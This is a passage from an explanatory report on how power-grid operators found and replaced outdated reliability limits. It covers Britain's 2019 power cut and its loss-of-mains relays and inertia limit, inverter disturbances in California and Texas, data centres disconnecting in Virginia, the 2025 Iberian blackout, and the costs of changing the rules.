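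The RoCoF relays, on the other hand, worked as intended but disconnected more generation than expected, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, the regulator and industry. Older sites below 5 MW could still legally use the 0.125 Hz per second setting. These losses came from a stale constraint, since following the rule caused the harm.

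The disconnections at 49 Hz are harder to classify. Since August 2010, the rules had allowed generators above 5 MW to stay connected down to 47 Hz, and Ofgem suspected that some owners had never made the change. It also heard that manufacturers might have built thresholds into some generators' electronics without the owners or network companies knowing, in which case a survey of relay settings would have missed those thresholds.

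Load shedding had the problem described in the previous section. The network companies disconnected 892 MW of demand by Ofgem's count, or 931 MW by the operator's, but demand on the transmission system fell by only about 350 MW, apparently because the disconnected circuits also carried a lot of small generation. The Cambridge working paper *What does the power outage on 9 August 2019 tell us* concludes that operators can no longer treat such generation as negative demand.

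The first failures at Hornsea and Little Barford came to 981 MW, slightly less than the 1,000 MW that the reserves were meant to cover. Inertia was 210 GVA.s at the time, according to NESO, so these two failures alone would have made the frequency fall at an initial rate of (0.981 × 50) / (2 × 210), or about 0.117 Hz per second, just below the relay threshold. Adding the 150 MW lost to vector shift raises the rate to about 0.135 Hz per second. On this simple calculation, the vector shift relays pushed the rate past the threshold of the other kind of loss-of-mains relay. The margin is too small to be sure, though, given how much the rate had varied from place to place in 2012.

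Customers might still have lost power if the relays had been up to date. The later failures at Little Barford brought the loss from the two large stations to 1,378 MW, and reserves due within ten seconds delivered 17% less than they should have. Ofgem thought that better delivery from the reserves would not have prevented the disconnections, but it did not work out what would have happened with different relay settings.

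The problem with the relays is clearer from a fault that could have happened that afternoon but did not. Three generators near Saltend, in northern England, were exporting a total of 969 MW. The operator had reduced their output so that losing them would not trip the RoCoF relays. But Ofgem found that a fault on both circuits of the line serving them would also have caused a vector shift, and the extra loss of generation would have made the frequency change fast enough to trip the relays anyway. The total loss would have been at least 1,600 MW, enough to cause a similar power cut without any malfunction at a large power station. The operator's policy was to guard against this combination only at times of higher risk, such as bad weather, or when it judged the cost worthwhile.

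The operator also met its minimum inertia requirement, with 50% more than the 140 GVA.s it needed. The requirement set a minimum for the whole grid, but whether a particular loss was safe depended on its size and on relays at thousands of sites the operator did not own.

### Replacing the relay settings

The industry had been trying to fix these relays for years. Studies for the operator pointed to the problem in 2011, and the working group first met in October 2012. In May 2014 it recommended that relays at sites of 5 MW or more should trip only if the frequency changed faster than 1 Hz per second, with a delay of 500 milliseconds. Existing synchronous generators could use 0.5 Hz per second with the same delay, because they were at greater risk of damage if a relay failed to detect an island and the grid reconnected out of step.

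The delay matters because frequency can behave very differently from place to place in the first half-second after a failure, especially near its source. A relay that responds immediately may react to a local swing, and waiting makes it more likely to respond to a sustained change instead.

The group considered 0.5 Hz per second for every site, but expected that owners would have to change the setting again within a few years. Its forecasts for 2020 reached about 0.56 Hz per second, for an 1,800 MW loss during low demand, strong wind and high imports. It therefore chose a higher limit to allow for further changes in the grid.

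A less sensitive relay is also more likely to miss a real island. The University of Strathclyde estimated the annual risk of a person being killed by contact with an undetected island. In the less favorable of the two generator control modes it tested, the risk rose roughly ninefold, from at most 0.27 in a billion to about 2.4 in a billion. This was still far below one in a million, which the group took as the normal limit of acceptability. The new setting thus slightly weakened the original protection against islands but gave much better protection against a national power cut.

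The group began with larger sites because it had well-established methods for modeling them. It surveyed 304 sites with about 5.2 GW of capacity and could not determine the type of protection at 90 of them. New sites of this size had to use the new setting from August 2014, and existing ones from August 2016. New sites below 5 MW generally had to comply from February 2018, when the rules also banned vector-shift relays at new sites. The older small sites, which made up most of the total by number, still did not have to comply.

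The Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme (2019) estimated that about 50,000 sites, with 15 GW of capacity, needed modification. A trial in the summer of 2018 had replaced vector-shift relays on 800 MW of generation at 72 sites on the south coast. Under the national program, owners applied for a fixed payment, made the change, and sent in photographs of the relay before and after. Some relays only needed reprogramming. Owners had to replace others, or could disable them if the generator was of a type unlikely to sustain an island. The power cut came just before the work was due to begin, with the first group of sites due for approval in mid-August 2019.

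The programme reached many sites quickly but made slower progress on RoCoF, where it mattered most. By 14 January 2021, according to the Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme's *Window 5 Report*, owners of 4,017 sites with 7.4 GW of capacity had reported finishing the work. Network companies had checked the evidence for 5.5 GW of this. Another 2.8 GW turned out to comply already. The operator reduced its estimate of the generation at risk from vector shift by 4,885 MW, but reduced its RoCoF estimate by only 216 MW, which was too little to change how it ran the grid.

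Owners of sites with sensitive RoCoF relays were slow to apply. The program extended a scheme that paid them an extra £5,000 for finishing within four weeks. Applications covered about 43% of the capacity at sites between 5 and 50 MW, compared with over 70% at sites between 1 and 5 MW. The compliance deadline moved from April to September 2022. By 2025, NESO was reporting that most RoCoF relays were set to 1 Hz per second.

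The operator could not relax its inertia limit as soon as the rule for relays changed. Owners first had to alter the equipment, and the operator then needed enough evidence to rely on the alterations when planning for a failure. The hazard had been known for about seven years when the power cut happened, and the final deadline for removing it came three years after the cut.

### From too little protection to too much

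With the new relay settings, 140 GVA.s of inertia could cover a larger loss of power. If frequency is allowed to fall at 0.5 Hz per second, that much inertia is enough for a loss of 2,800 MW, which is 1,000 MW more than the largest single loss NESO expects in the future. The requirement was now stricter than necessary, but the operator still had to pay for additional machines when the generators already running did not supply enough inertia, even though the relays that had made a slower fall necessary were mostly gone.

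Faster reserves also weakened the case for the old limit. After the 2019 power cut, the operator introduced Dynamic Containment, a service whose providers respond quickly to changes in frequency, which reduces the need for inertia. Assuming enough Dynamic Containment to cover each planned loss, NESO estimated that the frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz once in 26.1 years with a floor of 140 GVA.s and once in 25.9 years with a floor of 120. By this estimate, the extra 20 GVA.s gave almost no protection against a similar power cut.

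Ofgem approved lowering the limit to 120 GVA.s on 9 June 2023. That summer, sub-synchronous oscillations occurred on the grid, in which power swings back and forth more slowly than the grid's 50 cycles a second, and the operator postponed the change. It then lowered the limit in two steps, to 130 GVA.s on 28 February 2024 and to 120 GVA.s on 19 June, which let it gain experience at the intermediate level.

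In January 2025, NESO presented a review of the change. Inertia had been at or near the new minimum more often than before, but had never fallen below it. Up to the end of 2024, the frequency had never stayed outside 49.5 to 50.5 Hz for 60 seconds or more, and smaller disturbances showed no upward trend. NESO concluded that lower inertia had not caused any of the disturbances. It also estimated savings of more than £200 million.

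The oscillations returned in Scotland in 2024. National inertia was close to the minimum during one episode, at 125.6 GVA.s, but much higher during the others, and NESO found no correlation between low inertia and the oscillations. This supports NESO's decision to go ahead, although a handful of episodes is not much evidence.

The absence of a serious frequency event is weaker evidence still. The 120 GVA.s limit had been in force for only about six months by the end of 2024. If the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz about once in 26 years, six months without such a fall would be likely even if the lower limit had doubled the risk. The review could show that the grid ran normally at 120 GVA.s, but not whether the risk of a rare power cut had changed.

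On 22 December 2023, several sources of power failed at nearly the same time while the grid had 172 GVA.s of inertia. NESO simulated the event at that level and at 120 and 102 GVA.s. At 102 GVA.s, the simulated frequency stayed above 49.2 Hz, and its lowest point was only 0.026 Hz lower than at 172 GVA.s. This suggests that fast reserves now provide much of the protection against frequency drops that inertia used to provide, if they perform as the model assumes.

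NESO then proposed a minimum of 102 GVA.s in 2025. Several of the organizations it consulted were concerned about where the inertia would be, since a national total can look adequate while one region has very little. NESO accepts that low local inertia can worsen oscillations, and has begun work with the industry on regional limits. During the 2012 cable failure, the frequency had changed almost one and a half times as fast in one place as in another.

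## How did operators find out that a limit was out of date?

Britain's grid operator learned from studies in 2011 that its sensitive relays were a risk, eight years before those relays made a power cut worse. Operators elsewhere often had less notice. In California, Texas and Virginia, they learned of a problem when a routine fault made far more equipment disconnect than anyone expected, although the grid survived. Operators in Spain and Portugal found out through a blackout.

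### Disturbances that the grid survived

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire spread toward a group of high-voltage lines northeast of Los Angeles and caused 15 short circuits by the end of the day. The one at 11:45 a.m. lasted about 42 milliseconds before the grid's protection cleared it. It did not disconnect any solar farm from the network, but solar farms across Southern California still reduced their output by 1,178 MW. The frequency of the western grid fell to 59.867 Hz, well above the level at which relays start disconnecting customers, and recovered in about seven minutes.

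The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces standards for the high-voltage grid, investigated. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes most of the loss to two inverter behaviors.

About 700 MW disconnected because inverters miscalculated the frequency. An inverter calculates the frequency from how fast the voltage wave advances, and a short circuit can shift the wave abruptly. If these inverters measured 57 Hz or less, they disconnected within 10 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle of the wave. In 10 milliseconds, a 60 Hz wave advances by 216 degrees and a 57 Hz wave by about 205. A sudden shift of 11 degrees can therefore look the same as a fall of 3 Hz.

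Manufacturers had chosen this setting because of how they read PRC-024-2, NERC's standard for protection settings. The standard defined a range of frequencies in which a generator had to stay connected, and its table listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below. Many manufacturers thought this required generators to disconnect at once. NERC's investigators recommended clarifying that a generator may disconnect at those frequencies if it needs to protect itself, but does not have to.

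About 450 MW more was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is more than 10% above or below normal. After the fault, these inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. Some manufacturers regarded momentary cessation as riding through the fault, and some plants' connection agreements explicitly allowed it.

Many manufacturers had also taken their default settings from the 2003 version of IEEE 1547, which was meant for generators below 10 MW on local networks. The National Electrical Code encouraged this, because it required solar developers to buy inverters that had passed tests based on that standard. As a result, these settings had spread to large solar farms on the high-voltage network, where they conflicted with NERC's standard.

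Planners had not foreseen either behavior. Their simulation software could not represent the frequency error, so NERC's task force had to leave the error out even when studying the event afterwards. The task force also replaced the existing models of solar plants in the area with a generic model that included momentary cessation.

Southern California Edison (the local utility) and the state's grid operator found more cases once they knew what to look for. By May 2017 they had counted eleven, four on the day of the fire and seven over the next nine months. The largest loss after the first case was 579 MW. They may have missed others, because the utility's control system recorded output only about every four seconds, and an inverter could stop and restart between two readings.

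NERC alerted the industry in 2017 and 2018, and published guidelines on inverters in 2018 and 2019. On 9 May 2021, a component failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas. The station lost 192 MW, and solar farms up to 200 miles away reduced their output by 1,112 MW. *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a joint report by NERC and the regional reliability body, Texas RE, found that most of the owners and operators involved knew about the guidelines but were not following them.

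Compliance checks had not caught the problem either. PRC-024 required owners to document that their protection settings lay outside the range in which plants had to stay connected. Auditors checked these documents, but plants still disconnected within that range. Some inverters also had built-in protection that responded to the voltage at the inverter, even when the voltage where the plant joined the grid was acceptable. NERC and Texas RE also found several owners who had chosen their settings to comply with the standard and could not identify what equipment the settings protected.

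The next large disturbance near Odessa came in June 2022. ERCOT (2022), the Texas grid operator, counted 14 solar sites that lost a total of 1,709 MW, about 50% more than in 2021. Nine of the 14 had also lost output in 2021, and NERC's report, published about nine months before the 2022 disturbance, had identified eight of those nine. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more disturbances of this kind in the western states in 2024, including a loss of 1,046 MW.

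Operators keep reserves mainly in case a power station fails, and they assume that customers will keep using electricity through a brief fault elsewhere. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor came loose on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The protection worked as designed, clearing the fault within three cycles each time the switches tried to reconnect the line. But data centers in the area switched to their own backup generators, and demand fell by nearly 3.9 GW.

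*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the findings for PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, and the preliminary analysis by Dominion, the local utility. The data centers disconnected from the grid in two waves. Dominion recorded the first, of 2,970 MW, 24 seconds after the fault, by which time the switches had tried several times to reconnect the line. The loss of demand raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Demand in Dominion's area fell by 22%. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM's exports to neighboring grids rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW within 30 seconds. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centers reconnected within half an hour.

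The assumption that demand stays connected had become unsafe because so many customers of one type were in one place. Data centers accounted for 27% of Dominion's previous record demand, and the cluster in Loudoun County alone could use more than 4,200 MW. Each data center had its own voltage limit to protect its equipment, and switching to backup power was safe for each one individually. Germany's 50.2 Hz problem was similar, but there the grid risked losing supply from solar panels rather than demand from customers.

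PJM had already had two warnings. After the third event, it acknowledged that about 1,500 MW of demand had dropped off the grid in the same area in July 2024 and again in February 2025. It also compared the problem to the earlier one with wind and solar inverters, for which it had approved voluntary guidelines in 2019. Data centers had no equivalent requirement and were not subject to NERC's standards. PJM (2026) reported in September that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had raised a concern on 18 June 2026, five weeks before the largest event, that PJM's rules did not require large customers to ride through disturbances.

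On 16 November, PJM (2026) asked the commission to approve such a requirement, effective 16 January 2027. New data centers and similar computing sites of 50 MW or more would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have at least a year to comply. PJM expects the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event if it had been in force and data centers had followed it. PJM already serves about 10 GW of demand from such sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

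Disturbances like these give an operator real evidence with little harm to customers, but they tend to understate the danger because each one tests only the equipment running near the fault. After the first loss at Blue Cut, for instance, three solar plants with a combined output of 400 MW stayed off until the next day, reportedly on the operator's orders. NERC noted that the afternoon's other losses might have been larger if those plants had been running.

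### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 affected about 55 million people, almost all of them in Spain and Portugal, according to Bialek (2026). Power was back in Portugal shortly after midnight and in Spain by four in the morning. It was Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage on an alternating-current network depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the network and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage nearby when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Long lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so voltage tends to be high when the network carries little power. Operators can lower it with generators that absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises, or by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

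Most renewable plants in Spain did not respond to voltage. They ran at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power in a constant proportion to their output:

reactive power absorbed = k × output

Suppose the constant k is 0.2 and a group of solar farms produces 2,000 MW. The farms then absorb 400 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar) of reactive power. If they reduce their output by 500 MW for any reason, they absorb 100 Mvar less, and the voltage rises. They would absorb less even if the voltage was already too high, whereas a plant controlling its voltage would absorb more.

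On the morning of the blackout, the voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Around noon, power began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps left the lines less heavily loaded and raised the voltage. The table combines the times in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with Power Magazine's account of the minutes before the blackout.

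| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:19–12:22 | Second episode of power swings, which operators damp successfully |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
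| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

About 2,000 MW of generation disconnected in 20 seconds. Many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Load shedding then began automatically in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Load shedding is designed to correct a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

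ENTSO-E's investigators found weaknesses in several other rules and practices. Spain allowed the voltage on its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, compared with a limit of 420 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* explains that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts. The network could therefore be within its limit while some generators were already allowed to disconnect, and anyone checking either limit separately would have missed this.

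Conventional power stations did have to regulate reactive power, matching a reference value at least 75% of the time. But no rule specified how quickly they should respond, and falling short had no financial consequence. Some didn't meet the requirement. Staff connected and disconnected the shunt reactors manually, and had taken some out of service when the voltage was low during the power swings. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there wasn't enough time to connect the rest.

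Spain's renewable plants could have done more to control voltage. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that Spain had for many years required them to have this capability but had not used it. Spain revised its voltage-control procedure about six weeks after the blackout, and the operator planned to start using the capability in the last quarter of 2025. The solar associations expected the new procedure to take several months to implement fully, pv Europe reported.

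The parties disagreed about who was at fault. In June 2025 Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, blamed conventional power stations that had not absorbed enough reactive power and plants that had disconnected too early. The large electricity companies replied that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional stations to control the voltage that day. The solar and renewable associations pointed to the rule that had kept their members from helping. The government's committee found several causes, including unstable voltage, power swings and inadequate control of reactive power, according to a summary in WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the government also rejected the claim that dependence on renewables had exposed the grid to a blackout.

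All of them had something to lose, so the European investigation deserves more weight. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes a panel of 49 members led by experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout had not affected. The panel also included representatives of Red Eléctrica, its Portuguese counterpart, and regulators from a dozen countries. In its final report, published almost eleven months after the blackout, the panel avoided assigning legal responsibility. pv magazine interprets the report as spreading responsibility among Red Eléctrica, conventional and renewable generators, and the regulations. ENTSO-E's board chair, Damián Cortinas, said that "the problem is not renewable energy, but voltage control", according to Science Media Centre Spain.

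### Finding out before a failure

Before the blackout, Spain had records showing that protection was already disconnecting power plants because of high voltage. EPRI charts the number of hours in which substations exceeded 420 kilovolts and the number of plants that overvoltage protection had disconnected. It links the high voltages to solar farms that supplied customers locally and left the 400-kilovolt lines nearly idle. One of its sources is a 2023 presentation by a Red Eléctrica engineer. The records could not have predicted the date or size of a blackout.

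Measuring inertia can give a similar warning, although no meter reads the inertia of a whole grid. An operator can estimate it by adding up the stored energy of the large machines it knows are running, but this leaves out small generators and factory motors, which also slow changes in frequency. The operator can also wait for a loss of known size and calculate inertia from the RoCoF formula.

The British cable failure of 2012 shows how large the error can be. The lowest measured rate of frequency change implies an inertia of 216 GVA.s and the highest implies 149, for the same grid at the same moment. With a minimum of 140 GVA.s, the margin would be 76 GVA.s by the first estimate and only 9 by the second. Averaging over a longer period smooths out local differences, but it also gives the reserves time to slow the change in frequency, which makes the inertia look higher than it is.

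To find out whether the limit was out of date, engineers had to know the relay settings and the size of the largest likely loss, as well as the inertia. Even with a perfect measurement of inertia, the operator could tell only whether it was meeting the limit, as Britain's operator was just before the power cut of 9 August 2019.

An operator can also recalculate the risk that a limit was meant to control. Britain's operator did this and concluded that a minimum inertia of 140 GVA.s gave almost no more protection than 120. Simulations for South Australia indicated that one large generator could replace two in providing system strength. Disturbances don't reveal limits like these, because a limit that is too tight can stay in force indefinitely without causing the kind of incident that a loose one eventually leads to.

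Such calculations cover only the failures that someone thought to include. American operators planned their reserves around the loss of the largest single source of power. Before Blue Cut, they had little reason to consider that one short circuit might make many undamaged solar farms cut their output at once.

Simulating the inverters themselves can reveal such failures. After Blue Cut, manufacturers took recordings of the voltage wave from nearby substations and played them into their inverters. One model measured a frequency very close to 57 Hz, which confirmed the cause of the false trips. A manufacturer could have run nearly the same test before selling the inverter if it had a recording of an ordinary short circuit.

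NERC's task force also simulated how much worse a similar event could be, assuming that every large solar plant in the study area would stop supplying current when the voltage fell below a set threshold. With the threshold at 90% of normal voltage, a single severe fault affected about 7,200 MW of solar generation. At 75% it affected about 5,400 MW, and at 50% it affected very little. If the plants recovered within five seconds, the grid would have enough margin to avoid disconnecting customers.

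These results depended heavily on the model. If all 7,200 MW disconnected and stayed off, the simulated frequency fell to 59.37 Hz. Extrapolating from how the western grid had responded to real losses gave a minimum of 59.18 Hz, which suggested that the simulated grid was more robust than the real one. Southern California Edison used different assumptions about which power stations were running and how customers' equipment behaved. Its simulated grid lost 5,563 MW, and the frequency fell only to 59.62 Hz. Load shedding typically starts at 59.5 Hz, so the first two results implied that some customers would be cut off in the worst case, but Edison's did not. The task force considered it very unlikely that every plant would disconnect.

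Standard grid simulations treat the network's three phases as one balanced system and do not model the shape of the voltage wave. Electromagnetic transient simulations model the wave in each phase, so they can reproduce errors like the one at Blue Cut. NERC and Texas RE argued that such studies, done before the plants were connected, should have found every problem described in their reports on solar disturbances. That is plausible, but easier to say in hindsight. A simulation can only include protection that the manufacturer has disclosed, and some of the inverters in Texas had protection that the standard did not account for.

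### Stale rule, breached rule or wrong model?

After an incident, investigators have to decide whether a rule was out of date and needs rewriting, or was sound but broken and needs enforcing. The rule may also have been adequate, but the operator misjudged what was safe because it relied on a model that misrepresents how equipment behaves. One incident can involve all three problems, as the British power cut of 2019 did.

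Investigators can tell them apart by asking, as with Bhopal, whether full compliance would have prevented the harm. They can also run the planning model with the actual conditions and check whether it reproduces the event.

| Event | Stale rule? | Breached rule? | Wrong model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut, 2016 | Partly. Large plants used settings meant for small ones | Unclear. Manufacturers and NERC read the standard differently | Yes. Planning studies missed both behaviors |
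| Odessa, 2021 and 2022 | Partly. The standard covered protection settings but not all inverter controls | In performance, though the paperwork could still comply | Yes. Standard simulations were too coarse |
| Virginia, 2026 | Yes. Planning assumed that demand would stay connected | No. There was no ride-through rule to breach | Probably, in part |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Yes. Fixed power factor prevented a response to voltage | Yes. Some generators missed their requirements | Possibly. The parties dispute it |

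Blue Cut does not fit neatly into the first column. PRC-024-2 came into force on 1 June 2016, only eleven weeks before the fire, so the grid had hardly changed. The standard was defective from the start, because its wording suited spinning generators with conventional relays, and many of the plants it applied to had neither. The 2003 settings are a better example of a limit going out of date, although what changed was mainly where people used them.

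It is also unclear whether anyone breached the standard. The inverters disconnected while the real frequency was 59.867 Hz or higher, when the standard was meant to keep them connected. But they were set to disconnect at 57 Hz, as the manufacturers thought the standard required, and they did so when they mistakenly measured that frequency.

By the second Odessa disturbance, in 2022, investigators had already diagnosed the same gap between settings and behavior at most of the plants involved. This was therefore a different kind of failure, and better detection would not have helped much. NERC and Texas RE blamed a lack of clear performance requirements, which suggests that stricter enforcement of the existing text would have achieved little.

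The Virginia case is the clearest of the four. The line's protection worked correctly and the data centers were allowed to disconnect, so nobody broke a rule. The model is harder to judge, because PJM knew from two earlier events that data centers could disconnect but may not have been able to predict how many would do so after a particular fault. NERC's draft standards would require planners to collect data on when these sites disconnect and how they recover, which suggests that planners did not have enough of it.

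For Spain and Portugal, the competing explanations closely match the columns of the table. Each party mainly blamed someone else: Red Eléctrica cited breaches by generators, the renewable associations cited an outdated rule, and the large electricity companies said the operator had misjudged how much voltage control it needed. The panel found both generators that missed their requirements and a fixed power factor that prevented others from helping, which supports the first two explanations at least in part. pv magazine reported that operators could not see in real time how far generators' reactive power fell short of what the system needed, which is a reason to take the third seriously.

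A breach can also hide that a rule is out of date. If some power stations supply less voltage control than they should, nobody can tell from the blackout alone whether the required amount would have been enough. Investigators would have to simulate the same morning twice, first with every generator complying and then with renewable plants controlling their voltage. If the first simulation still ended in a blackout and the second did not, the old rule would be the main problem. Fining the power stations would then leave the grid exposed to another blackout.

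Such a comparison requires detailed recordings of what each plant did, which are often missing. In California, manufacturers could reproduce the false frequency readings because substations had recorded the voltage wave. But about another 100 MW of solar power had disconnected because protection inside the inverters detected too much current, and the manufacturers still did not know why when NERC published its report ten months later.

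## What does it cost to keep an outdated limit, and to change it?

In 2013, Britain's grid operator estimated that changing all the country's sensitive loss-of-mains relays would cost at most about £40 million and pay for itself within a year, but the final deadline for the work was September 2022. Meanwhile, the operator spent hundreds of millions of pounds keeping the grid within a limit that was needed mainly because of those relays.

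### What the old settings cost

To avoid tripping the relays, the operator paid either to reduce the largest possible loss, typically by cutting imports through a cable, or to run extra synchronous generators. National Grid's *Revised Cost Benefit Assessment* (2013) put the cost for 2013–14, in its central forecast, at £4.3 million for cutting imports whenever necessary and £241 million for running extra generators instead.

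The cheap method was not always available, because the operator could not always find someone willing to trade. The expected cost was therefore

cost = p × (cost of cutting imports) + (1 − p) × (cost of extra generators)

where p is the share of occasions on which a trade is possible. National Grid assumed that p was 99% in 2013–14, which gives a cost of about £6.7 million. For 2015–16 it assumed 90%, and the same formula gives 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 333.4, or about £38.6 million. The cost rises almost sixfold in two years although the relay settings stay the same, and 86% of it comes from the one occasion in ten when the operator has to use the expensive method.

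Actual spending also rose quickly. Managing the relays cost more than £100 million in 2018, according to National Grid ESO's *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme Request for Feedback* (2019). On the Saturday of a royal wedding that May, the operator spent about £1 million on extra inertia to guard against vector-shift relays, according to a presentation published by NESO. The Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme put the cost at £144 million for 2018–19 and £201 million for 2019–20. It was £256 million in the next eight months, because demand fell during the pandemic and fewer synchronous generators were running. Graham Stein, a manager at the operator, told Utility Week the cost was £150 million to £200 million a year.

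These figures count only what the operator paid to change how power stations and cables ran, and leave out the harm to customers who lost power in August 2019. They also provide a rough check on the 2013 forecast. The forecast cost for 2018–19 was £49 million if the largest possible losses stayed the same, and £253 million if the large new power sources then planned were connected. The actual cost fell between the two.

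### What the change cost

In 2013, National Grid estimated that changing the settings at sites of 5 MW or more would cost about £7.5 million. It assumed that 150 sites would need new settings at £10,000 each. Ninety of these had synchronous generators and would need a risk assessment at £25,000 each, and 36 of those would need further work at £100,000 each. The operator expected to save about £10 million a year, and possibly as much as £100 million.

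The estimate for smaller sites was much less certain. National Grid assumed there were about 4,000, half with RoCoF relays, and adopted £30 million as a plausible worst case. The program that began in 2019 had to deal with about 50,000 sites, partly because it also covered vector-shift relays.

That program paid owners a fixed sum, which Local Energy Scotland's *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme* (2021) lists as £4,000 for replacing a relay and £500 to £1,500 for resetting or disabling one. In the first round of applications, the operator approved 1,933 sites with 4,352 MW of capacity for about £6 million, according to National Grid ESO's *Window One Report*. That is about £1,380 per megawatt, or £3,100 per site. Later rounds cost more per megawatt.

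| Round | Sites approved | Capacity | Payments | Per MW | Average site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,933 | 4,352 MW | £6m | £1,380 | 2.3 MW |
| Two | 1,261 | 2,105 MW | £5.3m | £2,520 | 1.7 MW |
| Three | 943 | 1,457 MW | £3.0m | £2,060 | 1.5 MW |
| Five | 702 | 1,037 MW | £2.47m | £2,380 | 1.5 MW |

The second-round totals come from National Grid ESO, and the third-round totals come from its *ALoMCP Window Three Report*. The cost per megawatt depends heavily on site size, because resetting a relay takes about the same work at a small generator as at a large one. Owners of larger sites tended to apply first, so the cost per megawatt was lowest in the early rounds.

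The full program cost much less than the £100 million its managers forecast in early 2021. National Grid ESO's *ESO RIIO2 Business Plan 1 (2021-23) Incentives End of Scheme Report* (2023) gives the cost as £26.8 million, in a table of savings for 2021 to 2026. The program had already received invoices for £10.2 million by the end of 2020. If the £26.8 million excludes those, the total was probably about £40 million, close to the worst case from 2013. The invoices covered payments to owners, inspections and the network companies' administration, so the total excludes anything owners spent beyond the fixed payment.

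By May 2023, owners had changed the settings at 8,430 sites with 13.2 GW of capacity and had reported that another 6,059 sites, with 11 GW, complied. Together these sites made up 94% of the capacity the program was meant to cover.

### What the changes saved

National Grid ESO estimated that the relay program saved £209 million between 2021 and 2026, after subtracting its cost. It based this figure on a forecast that the old relays would have cost £236 million over the same period. That forecast looks low, since the operator had spent more than that in eight months of 2020.

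The same report also gives a much larger saving of £1.8 billion, which combines the relay program with fast reserves, contracts for extra inertia and a new policy on which failures to guard against. The operator modeled the cost of managing frequency in 2023 as £2.2 billion with none of these changes and £330 million with all of them. But it acknowledged that it would have found other ways to keep costs below £2.2 billion. The true saving was therefore smaller, although nobody can say by how much.

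Changes in how much the operator intervened are better evidence, because they do not depend on an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. The operator took 9 terawatt-hours of actions to limit the largest losses in mid-2020, 4 after the policy changed in 2021, and less than 1 in 2022. Some of the fall occurred because demand, which had been unusually low during the pandemic, recovered.

Lowering the minimum inertia requirement saved more money. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) reports NESO's calculation that the move from 140 to 120 GVA.s had saved £258 million. This is again the difference between actual costs and an estimate of what they would have been under the old limit. In 2023 the operator's model had predicted that the same change would save only about £70 million a year, and NESO calculated the higher figure less than fifteen months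 after first lowering the requirement. The large gap suggests that the estimates depend strongly on energy prices and on how often the grid would otherwise have run short of inertia.

NESO expects to save up to £96 million a year by lowering the limit further, to 102 GVA.s. That is up to £8 million for each month at the higher limit, and Ofgem took just over a year to approve the reduction. To keep the risk down, NESO also plans to buy another 200 MW of fast reserve, and expects this to cost far less than the inertia it replaces.

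| Amount | What it counts | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| £144m, then £201m | Actions to avoid tripping the old relays, 2018–19 and 2019–20 | Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme, from past spending |
| £26.8m | Cost of the relay program, possibly without spending before 2021 | National Grid ESO |
| £209m | Net saving from the relay program alone, 2021–26 | National Grid ESO, against a forecast |
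| £1.8bn | Saving in one modeled year from four changes combined | National Grid ESO, against a worst case |
| £258m | Saving from lowering the inertia limit to 120 GVA.s | NESO, against an estimate of costs at 140 |
| Up to £96m a year | Expected saving from lowering it again to 102 GVA.s | NESO, as a forecast |

The operator or its partners produced every figure in this table. The 2023 report was part of a scheme in which Ofgem judged the operator's performance, so the operator had a reason to present its savings favorably. But the case for changing the relays does not depend on the disputed figures, because the operator spent about £600 million managing the relays between April 2018 and November 2020, at least fifteen times what the whole program seems to have cost.

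The savings from the lower inertia limit are harder to judge, because the figure of £96 million a year excludes any change in the risk of a power cut. The change is worthwhile only if the grid stays about as safe as before, and the financial accounts don't measure safety.

An outdated limit can also lead an operator to pay for equipment that it may not need for long. In April 2020, the operator signed six-year contracts worth £328 million for 12.5 GVA.s of inertia, partly to help meet its 140 GVA.s minimum. Three years later, Ofgem approved lowering that minimum by 20 GVA.s, more than the contracts supplied. The contracts may still have been worthwhile, since the same equipment provides other services that keep the grid stable, and the operator estimated that getting the inertia from gas-fired stations would have cost £52 million more.

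### Why such a profitable change took so long

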